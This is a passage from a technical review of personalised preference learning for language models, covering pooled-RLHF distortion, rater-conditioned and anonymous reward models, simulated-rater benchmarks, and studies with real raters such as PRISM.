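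In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how decisive users are. At β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99.3% of the time.

Two answers are enough to show how the loss arises. Let β be 5, and suppose that A is worth 1 to 19% of users and nothing to the rest, while B is worth 0.1 to the other 81% and nothing to the 19%. The average utility is 0.19 for A and 0.081 for B. But A wins only 0.19 × 0.993 + 0.81 × 0.378, or 49.5%, of comparisons, so a pooled model prefers B and delivers less than half of the achievable utility. As B's value to the majority shrinks towards zero, and the share of A's supporters shrinks so that B still just wins, the ratio approaches

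(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this if each user contributes a single comparison, even with unlimited users.

More decisive users (larger β) make things worse because the sigmoid flattens out when β is large, so a strong preference produces nearly the same choices as a moderate one. When β is small, the sigmoid is close to a straight line over the relevant range, so an answer's average win rate tracks its average utility.

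Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. When the policy is free to move anywhere, its distortion is at least about β and at most on the order of β². When the policy must stay within a set distance of the original language model, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. It has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are drawn in a correlated way. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that does well in direct comparisons against any rival, and its distortion stays at about β/2 in all these settings. These figures are for the worst population the theory allows, so they don't show how much a typical one loses.

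If identifiers let the developers link enough comparisons to each user, they could estimate that user's utilities up to a constant, average the estimates across users, and bring the distortion down to 1. This would help even a system that gives everybody the same answer. But the method relies on users being inconsistent in a regular way, because a user who always picks the better answer never reveals how much better it is. And if β differs between people, a careful user with mild preferences looks just like a careless user with strong ones.

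### One rater's model, two raters' data

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates two coffee drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. In each round, one of them chooses between cups at two random temperatures, and the dataset records the choice but not who made it. A model that assumes a single rater learns a policy from this pooled data that serves lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker enjoys.

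Each drinker's taste follows a bell curve, so dislike grows with the square of the distance from the favourite temperature. If lukewarm coffee carries a penalty of 1 point for each drinker and the other's favourite carries a penalty of 4, the iced-coffee drinker picks lukewarm over iced 27% of the time, and the hot-coffee drinker does so 95% of the time. Lukewarm therefore wins 61% of these comparisons and, by symmetry, 61% against hot. Lukewarm would be a reasonable choice if both people had to drink the same coffee, because its average penalty is 1 point, against 2 for either extreme. The pooled model is wrong here because it can't choose a different coffee for each person.

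Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in text. They trained one small language model on short sentences and another on long ones, used them as simulated raters, and collected 32,768 comparisons. A third model tuned on the mixed choices wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either rater would. As a control, they simulated a single rater who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, and the tuned model learned to write both short and long sentences. The effect therefore comes from treating two people's choices as one person's, rather than from having two favourite lengths.

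### Choosing after learning who is asking

The game that Barreto and colleagues describe, in which a player picks an answer before or after learning who the user is, rests on a short inequality. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers answer y to answer y′. Then

E[ max(z, 1 − z) ] ≥ max( E[z], 1 − E[z] )

where E is the average over users. The left side is the expected satisfaction when the player knows the user, and the right side is the best possible without knowing.

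This holds because, for every user, max(z, 1 − z) is at least z and at least 1 − z. Its average over users is therefore at least E[z] and at least 1 − E[z], so it is at least the larger of the two.

| Users | z for three users | Best single answer for all | Best answer for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Agree | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Barely care | 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

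The gain equals E|z − ½| − |E[z] − ½|. It is zero whenever all users lean the same way, however much the strength of their preferences varies, and small when nobody has a strong preference.

The inequality assumes that the player knows z exactly. A real system has to estimate it, and a poor estimate, such as one based on a few noisy judgements, can turn the gain into a loss. Suppose that every user prefers y with probability 0.6. Giving everyone y satisfies 60% of them. If the system instead asks each user to judge the pair three times, independently, and gives them whichever answer they picked more often, it chooses y′ for 35% of users, and the expected satisfaction falls to 53%.

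### How many raters, and how many judgements from each

Barreto and colleagues also work out how much data a rater-conditioned model needs. Suppose that the developers draw m raters at random from the population that the system will serve, and that each one judges n random pairs. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its average loss on this data and its true average loss over all users is at most

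(1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18gm( W/n + B ) ) ]

The losses are capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The term g = ln(2/δ) grows with the confidence required, and equals 3.69 for 95% confidence. W is the variance of the loss among a single rater's judgements, averaged over raters. The formula divides W by n, the number of judgements per rater, because more judgements average this variation out. B is the variance between raters in their average loss, and is large if the model predicts some people well and others badly. More judgements from the same people don't reduce its effect, but increasing the number of raters, m, does.

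With 95% confidence, W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

| Raters | Judgements per rater | Total judgements | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |

Going from 10 judgements per rater to an unlimited number barely lowers the bound, while having ten times as many raters cuts it by about three quarters. Some of the remaining 0.042 is slack in the proof, since the formula would still give 0.025 for 100 raters if B were zero. The rest is a real limit, because 100 people are a small sample of the population however many judgements each gives.

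For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every judgement comes from a newly drawn rater. But the bound only measures how far the loss on the collected data can be trusted, and that loss may still be high. A model can learn almost nothing about a person's weights from one judgement, so to learn individual tastes it needs several judgements from each rater as well as many raters.

The formula so far applies to a model chosen in advance. But developers choose the model that fits their data best, and that model may be fitting accidents of the sample. Barreto and colleagues account for this by changing g to ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models needed to approximate every model the developers could have chosen. The true loss of the chosen model then exceeds that of the best available model by at most twice the new bound, plus a small approximation term.

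A family of rater-conditioned models includes all the pooled ones, as models whose output doesn't depend on the identifier, so its N is at least as large. If all users share the same preferences, the best rater-conditioned model is no better than the best pooled one, and any increase in N only weakens the guarantee. Since g and m enter the formula as the ratio g/m, a family that doubles g needs twice as many raters for the same guarantee if the variances stay the same. If users disagree, the best rater-conditioned model can have a much lower loss, which may far outweigh the weaker guarantee.

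The bound shows the direction of these effects but is too loose for choosing sample sizes. With no restriction on the models, ln N can be as large as (number of users) × (number of prompts) × (number of answers)² × ln(1/α), where α is the accuracy of the approximation. For 1,000 users, 100 prompts, 10 answers and α = 0.1, that is about 23 million. With 1,000 raters, the formula would give a bound of about 15,000 on a loss that can't exceed 1. Tighter results exist for simpler families such as logistic regression. The assumption of random sampling is also optimistic, because paid raters may differ systematically from the people who use the product.

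### Whether the raters differ enough

A model with shared features can learn only the features that its raters' choices reveal. If every rater in the earlier example gave brevity and warmth equal weight, their choices would reveal only the sum of the two. The model would predict these raters' choices well, but it might have no way to represent a new rater who likes brevity and dislikes warmth.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves a version of this idea for the existing users. In each round, the system receives the user's identity, offers them answers, records their choice and refits both the features and the weights. Its regret is how much less the user values the system's top answer than their own favourite. Kang calls the users diverse enough if their weights together cover every direction in the feature space that could change someone's best answer. This holds whenever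 no direction in the feature space has zero weight for every user. If the users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, for a broad class of learning methods, it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the true features belong to a bounded, continuous family that the model can represent, and that every user's favourite answer beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin.

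These assumptions may already guarantee enough diversity. Suppose a model has the wrong features, but the users' choices can't reveal the error because its scores for every user are nearly right. The fixed margin then ensures that each user's top answer is also right, so the error causes no regret. If this reasoning holds, the theorem's claim that diversity is necessary applies to a case that its assumptions rule out. Kang's result for a fixed dataset also suggests this, because it reaches a similarly fast rate from the same two assumptions without requiring diversity.

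The simulations don't settle the question because all the online runs used the same ten diverse users, so none tested users who were too similar. Total regret levelled off in all three runs, with substantial regret in fewer than 2% of 400,000 rounds, although one run still had occasional mistakes after round 379,000. There is therefore a stronger case for recruiting varied raters to serve newcomers, whom the theorem doesn't cover, than to serve the raters themselves.

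### Learning from anonymous judgements

Many datasets don't identify raters, but a model can still detect that hidden factors affect the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a spread of scores for each answer on Anthropic's HH data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models weren't given the instruction that applied. One of them attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden factors on the combined data, compared with 11% on the helpfulness data alone and 23% on the harmlessness data alone.

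On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. Scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted range of scores cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Separating the raters is harder. Dumoulin and colleagues recovered both coffee drinkers' tastes from the unlabelled choices by fitting a mixture of two raters. However, they had to specify the number of raters, and the same approach failed on the sentence-length data.

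The method in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* learns from comparisons without sorting the raters into groups. It first trains an encoder, without using any judgements, to turn each recorded behaviour of a robot or simulated vehicle into a vector. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected behaviour's vector from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds a few directions along which these differences vary most. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, since one user may like what another dislikes. A new user judges some pairs, and the method gives the most weight to the directions that best predict those choices.

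A second version trains the encoder with rater identifiers, so that it places behaviours chosen by the same rater close together. The hardest tests used a robot arm in a kitchen and simulated users who each wanted a different task done.

| Possible tasks | Accuracy with identifiers | Accuracy without | Task success with identifiers | Task success without | Task success, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
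| 2 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 33% | 27% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 80% | 24% | 18% |
| 4 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 5% | 0% |

Pooled models predicted users' choices with only 50% to 55% accuracy, so the anonymous version did learn something useful. In a simpler task, reaching for one of four targets, it matched the version with identifiers at about 93%. But in the kitchen, policies trained on its scores did little better than policies trained on a pooled model's scores. With three tasks, a difference of less than two points in accuracy went with a 56-point difference in task success.

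The mathematics suggests why the method can find the directions without rater identifiers. A rater's choice only decides which of two vectors the method subtracts from the other. Reversing the choice flips the sign of the difference but leaves the spread along each direction unchanged, apart from a correction for the average difference. The directions therefore depend much more on how the recorded behaviours vary than on what the raters chose. This works if people disagree about the things that vary most, as the simulated users did in these tasks, where each cared about a single objective. It could miss a quality that matters a lot but varies little, such as one wrong fact in a long answer.

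So finding features that a new user's weights can combine does not strictly require rater identifiers. The new user must still judge some pairs under a single identity, and the kitchen results suggest that dropping the other raters' identifiers can hurt performance.

Anonymous judgements also can't always show which preferences occur together in the same person. Suppose that half of all users prefer short answers and half prefer warm ones, and that both preferences are equally strong. The same people might want both, while everyone else wants long, cool answers. Or the two preferences might be independent, with all four combinations equally common. In either case, every comparison between the four kinds of answer splits 50 to 50, so a dataset with one anonymous judgement per person looks the same. Yet satisfying everyone takes two kinds of answer in the first case and four in the second.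 Two judgements from each person, linked by an identifier, would be enough to distinguish the cases.

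## Experiments with simulated raters

Researchers have mostly used simulated raters to study whether a model can learn individual tastes from text. These raters are formulas or models that choose between answers in place of people. Researchers can create 20 raters or 100, decide how much the raters disagree, and keep 500 more out of training. They also know each rater's true taste, so they can tell a model's mistake from a rater's whim and can score new answers that nobody has read. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, call human judgements the gold standard but say that collecting them throughout a method's development is often impractical.

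### Raters made from thirteen text features

Barreto and colleagues built their raters from 13 features that a computer can measure in any answer. Three are the lengths of the whole answer, its average sentence and its average word. Seven are the proportions of vowels, punctuation marks, alliterations, adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns. The last three count the words in the answer that repeat words in the prompt, or are synonyms or antonyms of them.

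Each rater likes or dislikes each of the 13 features, with a weight of +1 or −1, so there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible tastes. The rater always picks the answer with the higher weighted sum. For example, suppose one answer scores 0.3 higher than another on length and 0.1 higher on adverbs, and they are equal on everything else. A rater who likes length and dislikes adverbs picks the first answer, because its weighted sum is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 higher, while a rater with the opposite weights picks the second.

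The probability p that a rater likes any given feature controls how much the raters disagree. At p = 0.5, every pair of answers splits the population evenly, so no pooled model can do better than chance. As p approaches 1, the raters' tastes converge. The default settings were p = 0.7 and 60 training raters.

The training data were 60,829 pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. Each time a pair came up, a randomly drawn rater judged it. Both the pooled model and the reward-feature model started from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model, and neither had access to the 13 features. In the main comparisons, the reward-feature model learned 32 features of its own from the raters' choices.

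The researchers then drew 500 new raters, fitted weights to a few choices by each rater, and tested the predictions on a separate set of 985 pairs.

| Comparisons from each new rater | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The pooled model, which ignored the rater, reached 62.6%. The reward-feature model beat it by 8 points with ten comparisons but did worse with five or fewer. Some difficulty is unavoidable, because no method can guarantee to identify one of 8,192 tastes with fewer than 13 yes-or-no answers. Still, the gain of nearly 12 points between five and ten comparisons is oddly large after a gain of only 4 between one and five, and the paper doesn't explain it.

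Since these raters never make mistakes, a perfect model would score 100%. The 21 points still missing after 90 comparisons are therefore the model's error. With human raters, this error would be much harder to separate from the raters' inconsistency.

Accuracy for new raters rose as the number of training raters grew from 20 to 100, as the theory predicts. When the raters disagreed more, the pooled model became less accurate, while the reward-feature model's accuracy barely changed if it had at least 32 features. Drawing the training raters and the new raters from populations with different values of p lowered the accuracy of both models, but much more for the pooled model.

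Barreto and colleagues also compared several other ways of adapting to a new rater:

| Method | Accuracy with 10 comparisons | Accuracy with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward features | 70.5% | Not reported |
| Pooled model with its last layer refitted | 62.9% | Not reported |
| Small shared network, 3 layers | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| Small shared network, 5 layers | 52.4% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o with the examples in the prompt | About 50% | Not reported |

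The small networks follow a design by Park and colleagues that refits part of the shared model along with the raters' weights. These networks probably had too many parameters for so few examples.

The failure of the two large language models is more surprising. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the examples and applied their own standards, which have little to do with vowels or adverbs. To test this, they simulated a rater who always picks the answer that GPT-4 scored as more helpful. Gemini predicted 63.4% of this rater's choices with no examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o predicted 63.9% with ten. The models did better with this rater, whose standards were closer to their own, but the examples still did not help.

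The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It included instructions to act as "an impartial judge" and to be "as objective as possible". It presented the earlier choices as help in understanding the task, with no indication that they came from one person whose taste the model should predict. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a language model can infer when asked to imitate someone. Both models date from 2024, but newer results are also modest. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which used language models to simulate individual human evaluators, adding examples of the evaluator's own judgements improved performance by an average of 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

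**Choosing answers with the model.** Barreto and colleagues next tested whether better predictions lead to better answers. Two larger Gemma models wrote 40 answers to each test prompt. The pooled model and the reward-feature model, which was fitted to 30 comparisons per rater, each picked one. The researchers then scored both picks with the rater's true formula. Although the answers came from different language models than those in the training data, the reward-feature model's pick scored higher more often, and its advantage grew with the number of answers to choose from. But the researchers didn't train a policy on the scores, which would make any flaws in the reward model matter more.

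### Published reward models as raters

Because few people choose answers by their vowels, Barreto and colleagues ran a more realistic test with published reward models as raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on the PersonalLLM dataset. Each model was trained on human judgements, so its scores reflect the average preferences of some group of people.

These averages tend to agree, so the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. On those pairs, a single answer can match the choices of at most five of the eight models, or seven of the ten. The researchers then trained on all the models but one, fitted weights to 50 choices by the model left out, and repeated this for each of the 18 models.

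The reward-feature model matched or significantly beat the pooled model in most cases, but the gains were smaller than with the 13 text features, and there was no gain for some raters. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real people, because each published reward model already averages out much of the disagreement among its own raters. That is plausible, but real people would also add noise that reward models don't have.

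Zollo and colleagues created PersonalLLM to simulate many more users than there are reward models. They collected eight answers from strong language models to each of 10,402 prompts and scored every answer with ten reward models. A simulated user u is a weighted average of these:

R_u(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀R₁₀(x, y)

Here R₁ to R₁₀ are the reward models' scores, and w₁ to w₁₀ are the user's weights, drawn at random. One setting determines whether the users cluster around the ten original models or blend them more evenly.

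In a population of 1,000 such users, one answer won a majority of the votes on only about half of the prompts. Zollo and colleagues also gave a single reward model 1,000 written descriptions of people and had it judge as each person. One answer then won a majority on almost 90% of the prompts. Describing different people to one model therefore produced much less disagreement than mixing several models.

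More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the simulated users realistic. On questions from US opinion surveys, their answers had a similarity score of 0.839 with those of the US population, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched 59 of 60 demographic groups better than the older language models in the comparison did, but sometimes only slightly. For people earning less than $30,000, the score was 0.838, against 0.833 for OpenAI's early model ada. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users closely resemble people. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset whose tasks were artificial but hard enough that progress on them carried over to real applications.

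They also tried a very simple rater embedding. For each user, they subtracted the vectors of rejected answers from those of preferred ones and averaged the differences. They used the result to find the 20 most similar users among 10,000 earlier ones, and put three of those users' preferred answers in a language model's prompt. This worked slightly better than using the new user's own choices on unrelated prompts.

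### The tests of VPL

Poddar and colleagues first tested VPL, the encoder described earlier, on simulated robots. In one maze, some raters wanted the robot to reach one goal and the rest wanted another. The pooled model averaged the two rewards, and the robot trained on it went to the wrong place. With VPL, the robot reached the goal that the rater's comparisons indicated. VPL also beat the pooled model in a maze with ten goals and in a task where 100 raters ranked five places to put a bowl.

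The language tests used two datasets. In Pets, both groups of raters rank descriptions of birds highest and rabbits lowest, but one group ranks dogs above cats and the other does the reverse. The other dataset comes from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 has scored each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Each simulated rater judges answers by only one of these scores.

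| Test, using GPT-2 | Pooled model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, only dogs against cats | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two raters | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four raters | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The two-rater test makes the pooled model look worse than it would in ordinary use. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two raters agreed or had no preference. The pooled model could match only one rater on each remaining pair, so it could not do better than about 50%. Only about 4,000 of UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs remained. Averaged over all 64,000, the 25-point gain would be about 1.6 points. The test shows that VPL can tell the two raters apart, but gives little idea of how often this would matter.

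When all the training data came from a single rater who cared only about honesty, VPL reached 77.2% and the pooled model 77.0%, so the encoder did no harm. VPL still outperformed the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices that the encoder used to identify the rater. When they reversed half, which leaves no information about the rater, the two models performed equally well.

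Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model scored 61.61% on the four-rater test, almost the same as VPL's 61.49%. These scores don't show that the two designs are equally good, because VPL's result came from GPT-2, an older and smaller language model than Gemma, and the methods used different comparisons to identify each rater. The test also used the same four raters as training, so it didn't measure performance on new raters, for whom Barreto and colleagues designed their model.

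VPL was still competitive in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), which compared ways of choosing among 64 candidate texts for users of Amazon, Yelp and Google. It was the strongest of the methods that split a reward into shared and personal parts, but a lightweight ranking model that needed no labelled comparisons from the user did equally well.

### When the encoder's vector carries no information

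VPL's results depend on the scoring network using the rater's vector z. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim repeated the language tests with the newer models Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and much of VPL's advantage disappeared.

| Test | Language model | Pooled model | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
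| Pets | 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two raters | 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback, two raters | 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UltraFeedback, four raters | 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, four raters | 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

Kim and Kim checked for posterior collapse by counting active units, the numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between raters. On the four-rater test, VPL had no active units in any of six settings, so every rater had practically the same vector. But active units don't guarantee that z is useful. In some of the two-rater runs, about 90% of VPL's units were active, yet it beat the pooled model by only 0.1 points.

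These results aren't directly comparable with Poddar and colleagues' own. In the two-rater test, the pooled model scored 62%, compared with 50% in Poddar and colleagues' version. If both raters judged every pair, they must have agreed on at least about a quarter of the pairs. Poddar and colleagues also set the weight of the KL penalty to zero in their UltraFeedback tests, which removed the pressure to give every rater the same distribution. Kim and Kim used three small positive weights, so their comparison doesn't show whether VPL would also collapse without the penalty.

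Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, changes VPL in three ways. Two of the changes use each rater's imaginary opposite, as the earlier test for collapse did.

The first change is the penalty on encoders that ignore the reversal of a rater's choices:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ is the mean of the rater's vector, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, and μ′ and ℓ′ are the same quantities for the opposite rater. cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The penalty is zero if reversing the choices reverses the estimated taste but leaves the direction of ℓ unchanged. If the encoder gives both raters the same vector, the left-hand term reaches its maximum of 1. The weight η, set to 0.1, makes the variance count for less than the mean.

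The second change lets the model describe a rater with a more complicated distribution than VPL's bell curve. It transforms z in two steps, each of which multiplies the numbers in z by some amounts and then adds others. To control these steps, the encoder produces an extra list of numbers, c, for the rater and another, c′, for the opposite rater. Half their difference, (c − c′)/2, captures what changes when the choices are reversed and affects only the amounts added. Half their sum, (c + c′)/2, captures what stays the same and affects only the multiplication. For example, if a number is 3 in c and −1 in c′, half the difference is 2 and half the sum is 1.

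The third change is in how the scoring network uses the vector z. VPL appends z to the numbers that represent an answer, whereas the new method uses z to rescale and shift those numbers.

The penalty that gives the method its name is not always the most important part. On the four-rater test with the 8B model, the penalty alone left accuracy at 57.2%, with no active units. Adding the second change raised accuracy to 62.1%, but combining the second and third changes without the penalty gave the same accuracy. The penalty mattered more with the 3B model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

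The method also performed well despite random errors. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices, the 3B model still reached 61.4%, compared with 57.0% for VPL. It did less well with scarce data, reaching 58.1% with only two to four comparisons per rater, about one point above the pooled model.

### What simulated raters leave out

Barreto and colleagues' model predicts choices from a weighted sum of features, and their main simulated raters choose the same way. PersonalLLM's simulated users also choose by a weighted sum. Success on these tests shows that a model can recover this structure when it exists, but people's tastes may not have it. A simulated rater who likes long answers gives length the same weight in a recipe as in a condolence letter, while a person might not. A person might also want more detail only up to a point, or care so much about accuracy that no warmth could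 make up for an error.

Simulated tastes also stay the same, while people's interests change. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared the topics that users engaged with on consecutive days. On average, 63% of real users' topics appeared on only one of the two days, compared with 17% for synthetic users. Interests aren't the same as tastes in answers, but if tastes drift even somewhat, old comparisons will be less useful for real raters than for simulated ones.

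The simulated raters in the main tests never get tired or misread an answer. The tests with reversed choices add errors, but only at random. A tired person may make more mistakes late in a session or on long answers, and a careless person may usually choose the answer on the left. A model could learn these habits as if they were preferences, and tests with random errors can't show whether it does.

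Asking a language model to play a person has its own problems, even if it may seem more realistic. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) studied 550 conversations by 50 real users. When language models inferred users' attributes from what they had written, human judges found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations compared with synthetic ones. Language models that judged personalised answers also gave inflated scores that matched people's preferences poorly.

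*PRISM-X* ran the same experiment with real people and with GPT-4o playing people from the PRISM dataset, which produced about 25,000 simulated judgements. The simulated users roughly reproduced people's overall ranking of the methods. But they predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own repeated judgements did, differed far less from one another than real users did, and had stronger biases towards answers in certain positions. Such simulations may help researchers choose between methods, but they are least reliable on individual judgements, which a rater-conditioned model has to predict.

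## Studies of real raters whose identities were recorded

In studies of real people, rater identifiers clearly help a model predict the label or score that a person will give a single text. On present evidence, they help much less in predicting which of two answers a person will prefer, and reward models learn mainly from such comparisons.

### Rater embeddings in text classification

Researchers used rater embeddings to predict labels before using the embeddings in reward models. Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace the idea to 2021 in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between raters. The main alternative is to give each rater a separate output layer, but embeddings work better with thousands of raters who have each labelled only a few texts.

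In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of vector on eight datasets that link every label to a rater. The first is an ordinary rater embedding, whose values are set freely in training. For the second, the model learns a vector for each possible label, then averages the vectors of the labels a rater has given to other texts. Either vector is multiplied by a weight that depends on both the rater and the text, then fed into a small language model along with the text.

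Five of the datasets have more than 50 raters. On these, the language model BERT predicted individual raters' labels with the following accuracy:

| Task | Raters | Text only | Identifier pasted into the text | Rater embedding | Average of the rater's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 819 | 75.1% | 64.8% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Emotion | 82 | 63.0% | 60.9% | 70.0% | 68.5% |
| Funnier of two texts | 1,059 | 54.3% | 52.1% | 58.2% | 56.7% |
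| What a text implies | 496 | 40.8% | 40.8% | 44.2% | 44.0% |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 47.1% | 39.2% | 60.2% | 62.9% |

One sentence in the sentiment data was about people who had faced age discrimination. On a scale from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive), four raters gave it −1, 0, −2 and −2. The model that saw only the text predicted −1 for all four. The model with both vectors predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2.

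The average-label vector depends only on how often a rater has used each label, not on the texts they labelled. Yet it produced most or all of the gain on every dataset. Much of what the identifiers added was therefore information about each person's labelling habits, such as a reluctance to call anything very negative. This habit may reflect a real opinion or just a way of using the scale.

The humour task is the closest to training a reward model, because raters picked the funnier of two texts or called a tie. The rater embedding raised accuracy on this task by 3.9 points and the average-label vector raised it by 2.5, perhaps because some people call more ties than others. The effect depended on the language model, and with the large version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the rater embedding lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 52.0%.

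Adding the rater's identifier to the input as text reduced accuracy on four of the five datasets, by as much as 10 points. The digits in "rater 117" give a language model no information about that rater, and they overlap with those of rater 118, who may have quite different opinions.

Deng and colleagues also trained on 70% of the raters and tested on the other 30%. Neither vector improved on the text-only model for the held-out raters. On sentiment, accuracy fell from 43.9% to 40.8% with the rater embedding and to 37.0% with the average-label vector.

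### P-RLHF on summaries and on PRISM

Li and colleagues report their largest gain for P-RLHF on OpenAI's summarisation data, but it isn't evidence about real preferences. They selected the ten workers who had judged the most pairs and kept their identifiers, but replaced their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one.

| Workers | Pooled model | P-RLHF |
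|---|---|---|
| All ten | 58.9% | 91.0% |
| The seven who prefer longer summaries | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| The three who prefer shorter summaries | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Workers not used in training | 55.4% | 55.3% |

The test shows that an embedding can separate two opposite rules, given 23,299 comparisons, but it does not show what the ten workers themselves liked. The trained policy also wrote empty summaries for the three workers simulated as preferring shorter ones. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour, which it is for the simulated rule, but a person who likes brevity would presumably still want a summary.

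The test of P-RLHF on PRISM used real people's choices for training, but for evaluation GPT-4o played each user and compared P-RLHF's answers with those of a pooled model. Both models received each user's background and stated preferences as text, and P-RLHF also had a learned embedding. On 76 samples from 20 users, GPT-4o judged P-RLHF's answer to be at least as good in 62% to 66% of cases, depending on the type of embedding.

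Several features of this test make the figure hard to interpret. A tie counts as a win for both sides, so if a tenth of the comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each score 55%. With only 76 samples, the margin of error is about 11 points. Ten of the 20 users weren't in the training data, so P-RLHF had only the generic embedding for them. *PRISM-X* found that GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for individual PRISM users.

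Li and colleagues also trained a version without the written descriptions, so its only information about each user came from their choices. It scored 51% on the same 20 users, which could be below break-even once ties are taken into account, but 65% on a larger sample of 256 conversation turns from 70 users. The larger sample is better evidence that the embeddings captured something about the users, though the judge was still GPT-4o.

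Cai and colleagues' test on new PRISM raters is a more direct test of predicting real people's choices. Their best rater-conditioned model beat a pooled model, which had an accuracy of about 64%, by only 0.7 points. There is less room for improvement than the 64% suggests, because people are inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In a two-way choice, someone who picks their usual answer 85% of the time contradicts themselves about that often, and no model could be expected to predict more than 85% of their choices.

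### PEBS: a slope and an offset for each rater

Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), describes each rater with just two numbers. It leaves a pooled reward model unchanged and learns how each rater converts the model's scores into ratings:

rating = αₕ · r(x, y) + βₕ + error

The offset βₕ is rater h's baseline, which is high for someone who rates generously. The slope αₕ is how many points their rating rises when the model's score rises by one. A rater who rarely leaves the middle of the scale has a small slope.

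The simplest way to find the two numbers is to fit a straight line to each rater's ratings. With few ratings, however, the line depends heavily on chance. PEBS therefore pulls each estimate towards the population's average, an adjustment that statisticians call shrinkage. For the offset, the formula is

βₕ = ω · (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (population average)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of the true offsets across raters, and is unrelated to the τ in the policy's objective. V is the variance due to chance in this rater's own estimate, and it falls as their ratings accumulate. The weight ω is close to 0 when V is much larger than τ², so the rater gets roughly the population's offset, and close to 1 when V is much smaller, so PEBS mostly uses the rater's own estimate. The same formula applies to the slope, with its own τ² and V.

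Nobody can observe τ² directly. The spread of the fitted offsets overestimates it, because that spread includes chance errors as well as real differences. PEBS therefore subtracts the average V from the spread and uses zero if the result is negative.

On PRISM, Raj estimates a τ² of 115.7 for the offset, which means that raters' baselines differ by a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point scale. Individual ratings scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 23.5. If the model's scores are centred on zero for each rater, V for the offset is 23.5²/n, or about 552/n, where n is the number of ratings. Suppose that a rater's own estimate is 15 points above the population's average:

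| Ratings from this rater | V | ω | Offset after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.0 | 0.56 | 8.4 points above average |
| 20 | 27.6 | 0.81 | 12.1 points above average |
| 60 | 9.2 | 0.93 | 13.9 points above average |

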